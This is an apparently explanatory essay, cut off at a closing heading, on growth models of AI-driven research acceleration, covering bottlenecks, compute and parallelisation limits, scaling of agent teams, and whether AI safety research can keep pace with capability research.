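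Time delays are a more serious difficulty. The equations let chips, research and output all respond at once, but new factories take years to build. Ord points out that for growth to reach infinity, each trip round a feedback loop has to get rapidly shorter. This matters more here than in software alone, because two of the loops pass through physical construction. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

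### Is the economic loop working yet?

The answer depends on whose output pays for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that Y can stand for the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. Within a company, the loop already exists, because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, without any visible change in GDP. They cite revenue growth of around threefold a year at AI companies. However, outside investors still finance most of these companies' spending, based on the income they expect the companies to earn.

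There is much less evidence for the loop through the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The condition leaves out such obstacles because it assumes that the number of chips eventually grows in proportion to output.

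Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and that AI capabilities are already improving explosively. They doubt that the economy will follow soon. Double-digit growth, they argue, requires several things at once:

- AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy;
- people have to go on spending on the goods that AI makes cheap, rather than shifting their money to things that only people or scarce materials can provide;
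- somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain;
- automated research has to produce an explosion in technology.

Most of these requirements concern the goods production term and the step from output to chips. If the economic loop failed completely, the condition would reduce to f_S + 5 · f_H > 1, and the uniform threshold would rise only from 13 to 17 percent. Software and chip design could still improve explosively, but output would lag behind. Moll and Imas's objections therefore weigh heavily against a rapid explosion in GDP but much less against one in AI itself. The fifth requirement is an exception because it directly concerns the technological loops.

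Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Even at that rate, people would be about twice as rich after 15 years. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

Davidson and colleagues claim only that an explosion is possible. They say that whether it happens, and how fast, will depend on tasks that remain hard to automate, physical limits on building computing power, and the pace of automation. The Cobb–Douglas assumption matters most here because it rules out the case in which slow human tasks hold everything else back. They relax it later in the paper and find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

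### What a single r would miss

Automating research looks far less powerful in the many growth models that have one kind of technology and use the economy-wide r of about a third for it. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The network model gives a similar result for general research, whose weight of 0.53 is too low to cause an explosion even if AI does all of it. The model reaches a different conclusion about research as a whole because it separates out the two fields that make AI labour cheaper, and those have much higher values of r.

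All columns of the table use the same four-sector structure, and only the values of r differ. In the middle column, all three research sectors have the economy-wide value. In the last column, all three have the average of the separate values, about 2.1.

| Where AI does tasks | Separate r for each sector | r = 0.32 everywhere | r = 2.1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 13% | 46% | 11% |
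| Hardware research only | 20% | never | 47% |
| Software research only | 100% | never | 47% |
| General research only | never | never | 28% |
| Goods production only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When every sector has the economy-wide value r = 0.32, no single research sector can cause an explosion, and the uniform threshold is more than three times as high as when each sector has its own value. At 20 percent automation in every sector, growth explodes with the separate values but settles at a steady rate with the economy-wide value.

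Using an average r gives nearly the right threshold for uniform automation but ranks the sectors wrongly. It makes general research seem to need the least automation to cause an explosion, only 28 percent, when with separate values it is the one sector that can never cause an explosion alone. It also makes hardware research seem to need more than twice as much automation as it does. Automation is unlikely to be uniform, because AI companies have the strongest reasons to automate their own work first, so a model with an average r would be least reliable in the cases most likely to occur.

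## Can slow sectors or tasks hold back the fast ones?

Slow sectors or tasks can hold back the fast ones if they are essential and nothing else can replace them. Davidson and colleagues' baseline excludes this case by setting θ to 1, but most estimates of θ are lower. When θ is below 1, the tasks that still need people limit output. That limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, and much of the disagreement between forecasts is about how fast this happens.

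### A ceiling on research input

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 100, and each group does half of the research tasks. AI labour then grows to 10, 100 or 1,000 times its original amount while the number of researchers stays the same. The table shows research input relative to its starting level.

| AI labour | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
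| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.35 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At θ = 0.5, research input S depends on AI labour N and human labour L as follows:

S = 1 / (f²/N + (1 − f)²/L)

With f = 0.5, S starts at 200 and rises to 364, 396 and 399.6. It never reaches 400, because the human term stays at 0.25/100 however small the AI term becomes. Similarly, if a project has two stages of six months each and AI finishes one of them in an afternoon, the project still takes six months.

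Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that whatever is essential but hard to improve limits growth. When θ is below 1 and a product becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending shifts towards the slow sectors, whose growth then counts for more in the total. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Aghion and colleagues find that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

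Computers fit this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out that the share of US business income going to computers rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

### What past automation implies

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses US data since 1950 to measure how much these "weak links" have mattered. In the paper's model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch from people to machines when the two cost the same. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in the private business sector.

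They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks soon reach the ceiling.

The 87 percent depends on two uncertain inputs. The first is θ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. At θ = 0.1 the figure falls to 57 percent. The second is which tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each sector's tasks and estimate how far firms had automated them. It put the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was half as fast as these estimates imply, the measured advantage of machines shrinks from 3.6 points a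 year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

The same model gives the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks earn a share s of income and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(θ/(1−θ))

Software earns about 2 percent of US income, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent at θ = 0.3. Perfectly automating all cognitive work, which is taken to earn a third of income, would raise output by a little under 20 percent. These results are sensitive to θ. Automating cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent at θ = 0.5 and more than triple it at θ = 0.75.

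In Jones and Tonetti's projections, new ideas improve machines, which leads firms to automate more tasks. If machines improve at the rate they have in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the 2040 growth figure to 13 percent.

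Both cases assume that the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks. In the slower case, however, the economy's path looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not this 3 percent remains, so nobody could tell from growth figures in those years which path the economy was on.

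Even the faster case uses a single ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is 1/3 for every kind of idea. Machines respond more strongly to new ideas than in the slower case, but ideas about AI are as hard to find as ideas about anything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a model with a single stock of ideas cannot include AI that improves AI, or let innovators target the bottlenecks, where an improvement would help most. Coey admits that suggesting these extensions is much easier than building them.

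Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones and Tonetti and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner than they do.

### Why AI may speed up some fields far more than others

Weak links also operate inside a research field. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field:

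- the share of research tasks that AI can do;
- how productive AI is at those tasks;
- how strong the bottlenecks are, which depends on θ.

Software design is nearly all thinking, whereas drug development also involves many experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step in drug development. But researchers still have to find a compound that disrupts the disease without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. According to Benjamin Jones, AlphaFold has not sped up the whole process much.

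The table shows how many times faster research becomes for the same budget in Benjamin Jones's model, using invented shares for the two fields. AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks that people now do in software design and 25 percent in drug development. In both fields, θ is 0.5, and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Productivity of machines at their tasks | Drug development | Software design |
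|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 14 |
| 100 times | 3.4 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 225 |

In drug development, raising machine productivity from 100 times to infinity adds little speed, because people still do three-quarters of their old tasks. In software design, the same change nearly quadruples the speed. The limit of 4 for drug development is optimistic, since it assumes that every machine, including centrifuges and microscopes, becomes infinitely productive. If half of the machine work stayed as it is, the limit would be 2.25.

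The ceilings in this model are higher than in Jones and Tonetti's thought experiment because a laboratory can move its budget between tasks. If θ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of costs, output rises by half when all other inputs stay where they are. A laboratory that spends the savings on its remaining tasks can progress 2.25 times as fast as before.

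The value θ = 0.5 comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. (It appears as −1 in the 2025 paper, which uses θ for a different exponent.) That study compared research teams with different members, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing people with machines. As an everyday check, Jones notes that computers do in a minute statistical calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

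At this value, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks people now do in a field, however well it does the rest. For the whole economy to speed up tenfold, many fields would have to pass that point, because the economy has bottlenecks of its own. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck.

### How fast must automation be?

The ceilings described so far apply when the set of automated tasks is fixed. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth still occurs with θ below 1 if the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks fast enough. For a single research sector, Tadepalli's condition for fast enough automation is that λμ/((1 − θ)β) has to be above 1, where μ is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the human share of tasks. That improvement raises the ceiling on research input by μ/(1 − θ) percent, which speeds up research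 by λμ/(1 − θ) percent. This gain has to exceed the β percent lost to diminishing returns.

For example, if λ and β are both 1 and θ is 0.5, μ must be above 0.5, so each doubling of technology must remove more than 29 percent of the remaining human tasks. If λ is 0.5 instead, each doubling must remove more than half of them. A field in which extra researchers help less therefore needs faster automation to reach the same threshold.

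An explosion requires automation to speed up as technology improves. Automating a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year would raise the ceiling at a steady rate, much as a growing population does, and technology would settle into steady growth.

### Does AI take over research tasks fast enough?

Tadepalli uses data on recent AI progress to estimate two ratios that must both exceed 1 for an explosion. The capability ratio measures whether automation spreads fast enough, and the efficiency ratio measures whether AI labour becomes cheap fast enough.

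Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates automation from time horizons. These come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The calculation then has four steps:

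1. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days.
2. Going by the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.
3. Only 46 percent of the growth in horizons comes from better software. The rest comes from more computing power, which the model holds fixed.
4. Together these figures imply that better software alone removes about 69 percent of the remaining human work each year.

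With θ at 0.61 and research staff at leading laboratories growing about 2.4-fold a year, the capability ratio is 3.45. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, far closer to the threshold, because the computing power needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the research workforce grows.

Tadepalli then draws each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws. Only efficiency falls short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The firmer conclusion is that the cost of AI labour is more likely to be the obstacle than the extent of automation, because the efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws.

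The choice of θ matters less here than one might expect. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the capability ratio would be about 1.9, and even at θ = 0, where no task can make up for another, it would be about 1.35. The two models differ mainly in the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks a year, or 4.2 percent in the computer industry, whereas Tadepalli's figure for AI research is 69 percent.

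That figure could easily be too high. METR's tasks have clear instructions and measurable results, but long research projects often have neither. If people still have to do some short tasks, such as deciding which result to trust, AI with a longer time horizon will automate less of the work than the calculation assumes.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents a shortage of computing power for experiments as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments.

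In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate this elasticity from how much computing power per researcher OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. When its relative price fell by 1 percent, the companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per researcher. An elasticity of 2.6 means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, so many automated researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power.

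But the leading models also grew, so an experiment on a near-frontier model now takes far more computing power than it did in 2014. Whitfill and Wu repeat the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of computing power. The estimate drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, a thousand times as many researchers running the same number of experiments would make no extra progress.

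Whitfill and Wu do not say which estimate is right. The data on raw computing power are better, but if that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The lower estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu have no figures for research computing at each company, so they assume it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data provide little evidence of what companies do when that number changes.

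Both estimates also come from a decade in which computing power became cheap relative to researchers. Automated research would instead make researchers plentiful and leave computing power scarce, and no company has yet worked under those conditions at scale.

Researchers can run more experiments on a fixed amount of hardware by testing ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain of this kind raises the ceiling once but does not change the condition for an explosion. For small tests to keep raising it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from them. More chips would also raise the ceiling, so if experiments are the bottleneck, an explosion would depend much more on the feedback loops that improve hardware and produce more of it.

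## How far can research be sped up by adding researchers?

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips and automated researchers would have to wait for some experiments to finish before planning the next ones. Most growth models leave out this constraint, so they imply that a large enough workforce can produce any pace of progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has a speed limit at any given moment, and that better technology can raise it. If so, whether AI research accelerates explosively depends partly on how fast the limit rises. Researchers have barely studied that question, and the evidence from large teams of AI agents is mixed.

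### Why doubling the researchers doesn't double the pace

Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers try an average of about 9.6 different ideas, 100 try about 63, and 1,000 try practically all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6. With perfect coordination, 100 researchers would cover all 100 ideas, and another 900 would add nothing until new ideas appeared.

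Some work also has to happen in order, which Trammell calls serial depth. In a training run, some computations need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. The delays are longer in medicine. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that however good a drug is, patients' bodies need time to process it, and side effects take time to appear.

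A laboratory can't avoid waiting for results by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit. Storing every possible version of it would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

Finally, somebody has to divide up the work and combine the results. Among 10 researchers there are 45 pairs who might need to exchange findings, and among 100 there are 4,950. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But today's copies also have the same biases, so they are more likely to overlook the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

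### What a constant λ assumes

A λ below 1 allows for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of research. At λ = 0.5, a workforce a million times as large makes progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

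Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, is a simple formula with a limit. If a share p of the work can be split among N workers and the rest can't be sped up, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/N)

Duraisamy (2025) applies Amdahl's law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If 40 percent of the work becomes 90 times as fast, the whole becomes only about 1.65 times as fast. The table compares a constant λ of 0.7 with Amdahl's law for research in which 90 percent of the work can be divided among researchers.

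| Researchers, relative to today | Pace with λ = 0.7 | Pace with Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 25 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 16,000 | 10.0 |

The two formulas would be very hard to tell apart using data from a field that had grown tenfold, even if λ were easy to separate from β. With thousandfold growth, their results differ by a factor of nearly 13.

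Automation could easily bring an increase of that size. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Forecasts of what this larger workforce would achieve rely on data about much smaller ones. For example, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of research effort, which lets them use historical data on people to predict the effect of AI.

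### A limit that technology can raise

Trammell's alternative, which a longer paper called *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* develops, keeps the idea that technology depends on research input but limits how much input is useful. Useful input is the smaller of two quantities: the raw input S, and the amount that current "parallelisation technology" can divide, coordinate and recombine. One example of this technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project. If P is the most research input that current tools can absorb, the ideas production function becomes

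dA/dt = min(S, P)^λ · A^φ

Suppose that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that S rises by 1 percent whenever software efficiency A improves by 1 percent. In a simple version of the model, the same improvement raises P by m percent. If m is below 1, S eventually overtakes P, and from then on the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λm − β). Growth explodes only if λm is greater than β, or equivalently if m is greater than 1/r. Trammell's three cases, with r above 1, are then:

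- **Conventional explosion (m of 1 or more).** Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input, so P does not hold back growth.
- **Slower explosion (m between 1/r and 1).** Parallelisation technology falls behind research input but still improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.
- **No explosion (m of 1/r or less).** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

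Trammell describes the middle case as parallelisation technology improving faster than "the technological frontier". This matches the condition above if keeping growth steady requires 1 percent more research input for each 1 percent advance of the frontier.

The next table uses Chan and colleagues' values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. P equals S at the start. The threshold 1/r is 0.72.

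| m | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 0.85 | 88% | 26 months | 38 months |
| 0.72 | 100% | 41 months | never |
| 0.5 | 124% | 9 years 3 months | never |

In all four rows, r is about 1.4. An r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed hardware, but it is no longer enough.

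The limit might also be far above today's research input. Suppose current tools could coordinate ten times as much research as a laboratory now does, and m is 0.5. Growth then follows the conventional path for about 16 months, until software is 100 times as efficient and progress is six times as fast. At that point the limit takes effect and growth begins to slow. Until then, growth data alone could not distinguish this path from the beginning of an explosion.

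*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the same threshold for a laboratory that moves a rising share of its automated researchers away from capability research. Researchers whose work nobody can use affect progress in the same way as researchers who have been moved, so both count as lost. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth becomes exponential rather than explosive if the lost share rises to 47 percent by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and to 85 percent by the time it is a thousand times as capable. A constant lost share only delays the explosion, which would take 2.6 times as long if half the workforce were lost throughout.

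A fixed minimum time for each new generation of AI would be a stricter limit. Ord finds that growth would then speed up as machines took over the research, but settle at a fast exponential rate. For example, if each generation were twice as efficient as the last and took at least three months, efficiency could grow at most 16-fold a year.

### Would the limit matter in practice?

It is hard to name a field of science in which extra researchers stopped contributing, which suggests that the limit is usually far away. Trammell agrees that a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important constraint, because parallelisation technology improved fast enough to keep up with their numbers. But it had a long time to do so. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the US took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They estimate that with full automation, current efficiency gains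 would produce the same increase in AI research labour within months or years.

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, presented in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, has a separate parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. If that parameter is a constant λ, Trammell's objection to standard models still applies, because a large enough workforce could then produce any pace of research.

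Chan and colleagues also consider long training runs, which can take three months or more, and suggest two ways to work around them. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training can bring a new model to a given level sooner. Either would raise the limit, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can achieve.

Serial work may also matter less than it seems. Scherer (2011) compared trying several research approaches at once with trying them in sequence. Combining the two was more profitable, but allowing more than two rounds made little difference. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could get most of the benefit of learning from earlier results in a few rounds.

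Trammell mentions that each AI researcher may also become more intelligent and better at judging which experiments to run, which would speed up research even if a laboratory couldn't use any more of them. Switching from people to AI could raise the limit sharply, but only once, because copies are easier to coordinate. That would delay when the limit takes effect but wouldn't change m.

### How do results scale with the number of AI agents?

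Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with teams of AI agents and finds that larger teams solve many problems faster but help much less on problems that a small team can't solve. On harder problems, the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse, meaning each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last. By contrast, Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that each doubling of research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast.

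If Naam is right that returns are logarithmic, software progress on fixed hardware would eventually slow down rather than explode. The growth rate of A would be proportional to log(C·A)/A^β, and for any β above 0, the denominator eventually grows faster than the logarithm.

But most of these experiments measure how many problems a team solves, not how fast research proceeds. A test score can't rise above 100 percent, so it must eventually flatten even if the agents keep improving. Naam also acknowledges that the experimental data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the results.

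Evidence from inside AI companies is also hard to convert into λ. Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured research input and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1, and doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a thousand times the input. However, the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free, and researchers could make more progress from the same number of experiments by choosing them better.

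Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a more favourable result from 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Language models estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours of work by this measure on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. One person can evidently direct a lot of AI work in a day, although the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress.

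METR's report on Anthropic comes closer to measuring progress itself. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Even if it is correct, a doubled pace is little evidence of what a workforce a thousand times as large would achieve.

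### The Navier–Stokes result

The largest well-known case is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, published in September 2026. Naam describes a run in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which equals about 100 years of uninterrupted work by a single agent. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

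A single run with one team size can't show how much the extra agents contributed. With 100 agents, the same work would have taken about a year if λ were 1, about five weeks if it were 0.5, and about six days if it were 0.1. It is also unclear how much of the method came from the agents. *Live Science* reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

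Mathematics suits large teams because a computer can check a finished proof. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, each with a 0.1 percent chance of finding a correct proof. About ten will succeed, and a proof checker can find them among the 9,990 failures. Without a checker, reviewers who mistake 1 percent of the failures for successes would accept about 100 wrong answers along with the ten right ones. Adding agents would produce more right and wrong answers for the reviewers to sort through.

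AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test without a checkable answer. Leading AI agents were given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and left more than half of their model budget unspent, so more resources alone would probably not have helped. The test had only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

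AI research lies somewhere between these examples. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who cites the 88-hour result and argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, because both reward great persistence in pursuing many fairly easy improvements. The comparison fits work such as making training faster, where researchers can measure each improvement, but it fits less well when they have to choose a new direction or judge whether a small experiment's result will hold up at full scale.

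OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing code to run and serve models. The limit on useful research input may therefore vary as much between tasks as between fields, including AI safety.

### How could researchers measure the limit?

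Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Because all groups would start from the same code, differences in their progress would mainly reflect group size rather than the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

For example, suppose teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents each work for a week. If the team of 100 makes 3.2 times as much progress as the team of 10, and the team of 1,000 makes 10 times as much, the results fit a constant λ of 0.5. If the team of 1,000 makes only 4 times as much progress as the team of 10, it is probably close to a limit. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and repeat the test to see how far the limit moves. To estimate m, they would also have to compare that movement with the overall improvement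 in AI software over the same period.

The longer paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time, but if one works only with the other, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. If most of the improvements turn out to be independent, that would suggest that much larger teams could have made the same progress faster.

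The records for such a study already exist, because programmers compete publicly to train NanoGPT as fast as possible. METR (2026) considers such contests useful for comparing AI agents with people over time. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, or more if improvements become harder to find. The estimate doesn't show how much sooner a larger team would have finished, so Trammell's experiment fixes the time and varies the number of agents.

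Results from NanoGPT may still be too optimistic for leading AI models. Training NanoGPT takes minutes, so agents can test an idea, learn from the result and try again many times a day. If a training run lasted three months, they could do so only four times a year.

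## Is AI safety research harder to speed up than AI development?

Some AI safety research is probably harder to speed up than AI development. AI agents have already beaten human researchers on safety problems where results can be clearly scored, but judging whether an AI system is safe overall is much harder to automate. People who expect safety research to fall behind give several reasons, which correspond to different parameters in a growth model.

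### Four claims about safety research

Let B be the level of safety technology, L the number of human safety researchers, N the amount of AI labour working on safety, and A the general level of AI technology. If research tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then

growth rate of B = (N^f · L^(1−f))^λ · A^p / B^β

The exponent p covers spillovers from AI progress other than extra labour, such as better models for safety researchers to study. Each of these claims makes one parameter less favourable for safety than for AI development:

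- safety work divides less well among many researchers (lower λ);
- safety problems get harder faster as researchers solve the easy ones (higher β);
- AI can do a smaller share of the tasks (lower f);
- general AI progress helps safety research less in other ways (lower p).

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of each. AI technology becomes ten times as good and a laboratory buys ten times as many chips, so AI labour grows 100-fold while the number of people stays the same. Safety technology starts at a level of 1 and was improving by 10 percent a year before the change.

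| Parameters | Initial speed-up | Safety technology after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 1, f = 0.8, p = 0.2 | 30 times | 4.0 | 16 |
| λ lowered to 0.4 | 7 times | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| β raised to 2 | 30 times | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| f lowered to 0.4 | 7 times | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| p lowered to 0 | 19 times | 2.9 | 11 |

When only AI labour grows, halving λ has the same effect as halving f, because the speed-up depends only on their product. We therefore can't tell from a measured speed-up which of them is low, but the remedies differ. If the laboratory also hired 100 times as many people, research would become 63 times as fast with the low f but only 10 times as fast with the low λ. A higher β makes no difference at first, so early success in automating safety research is poor evidence about β.

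### Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth

The claim about λ goes back at least to a 2013 blog post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He asked whether slower growth would make "friendly" AI, meaning AI with safe goals, more likely to arrive before unfriendly AI.

Yudkowsky expected friendly AI to be held back mainly by how much of the research has to happen in sequence. Friendly AI seemed to depend more on mathematics and new insights, whereas developers could cobble together unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. Work on unfriendly AI would therefore be easier to divide among researchers. It would probably also benefit more from computing power, which is a claim about spillovers. Since economic growth provides more researchers and more computing power, it would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly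 AI. Yudkowsky preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035, but expected that deliberate attempts to slow growth would have little effect and often be risky.

One reader objected that the argument needed many claims to all be true, and put the probability of that below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps. In the same discussion, he put the odds that friendly AI involves problems that are unusually hard to divide among researchers at between 2:1 and 4:1, and called this the argument's main weak point.

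Another reader doubted that safety research was closer to its limit than chip research. Chip research was already well funded, so it had probably used up more of the gains from adding people, while safety research was tiny. A field can have a low λ at large sizes and still benefit greatly from its first few hundred researchers.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work* makes the opposite argument. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately, which should help fields whose work is hard to divide among researchers.

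Running a thousand copies of an AI researcher adds parallel labour, but a single AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast can do ten years of thinking in one year. Faster thinking would help safety theory most, because theoretical work needs few experiments.

### Soares's 25-year chunks

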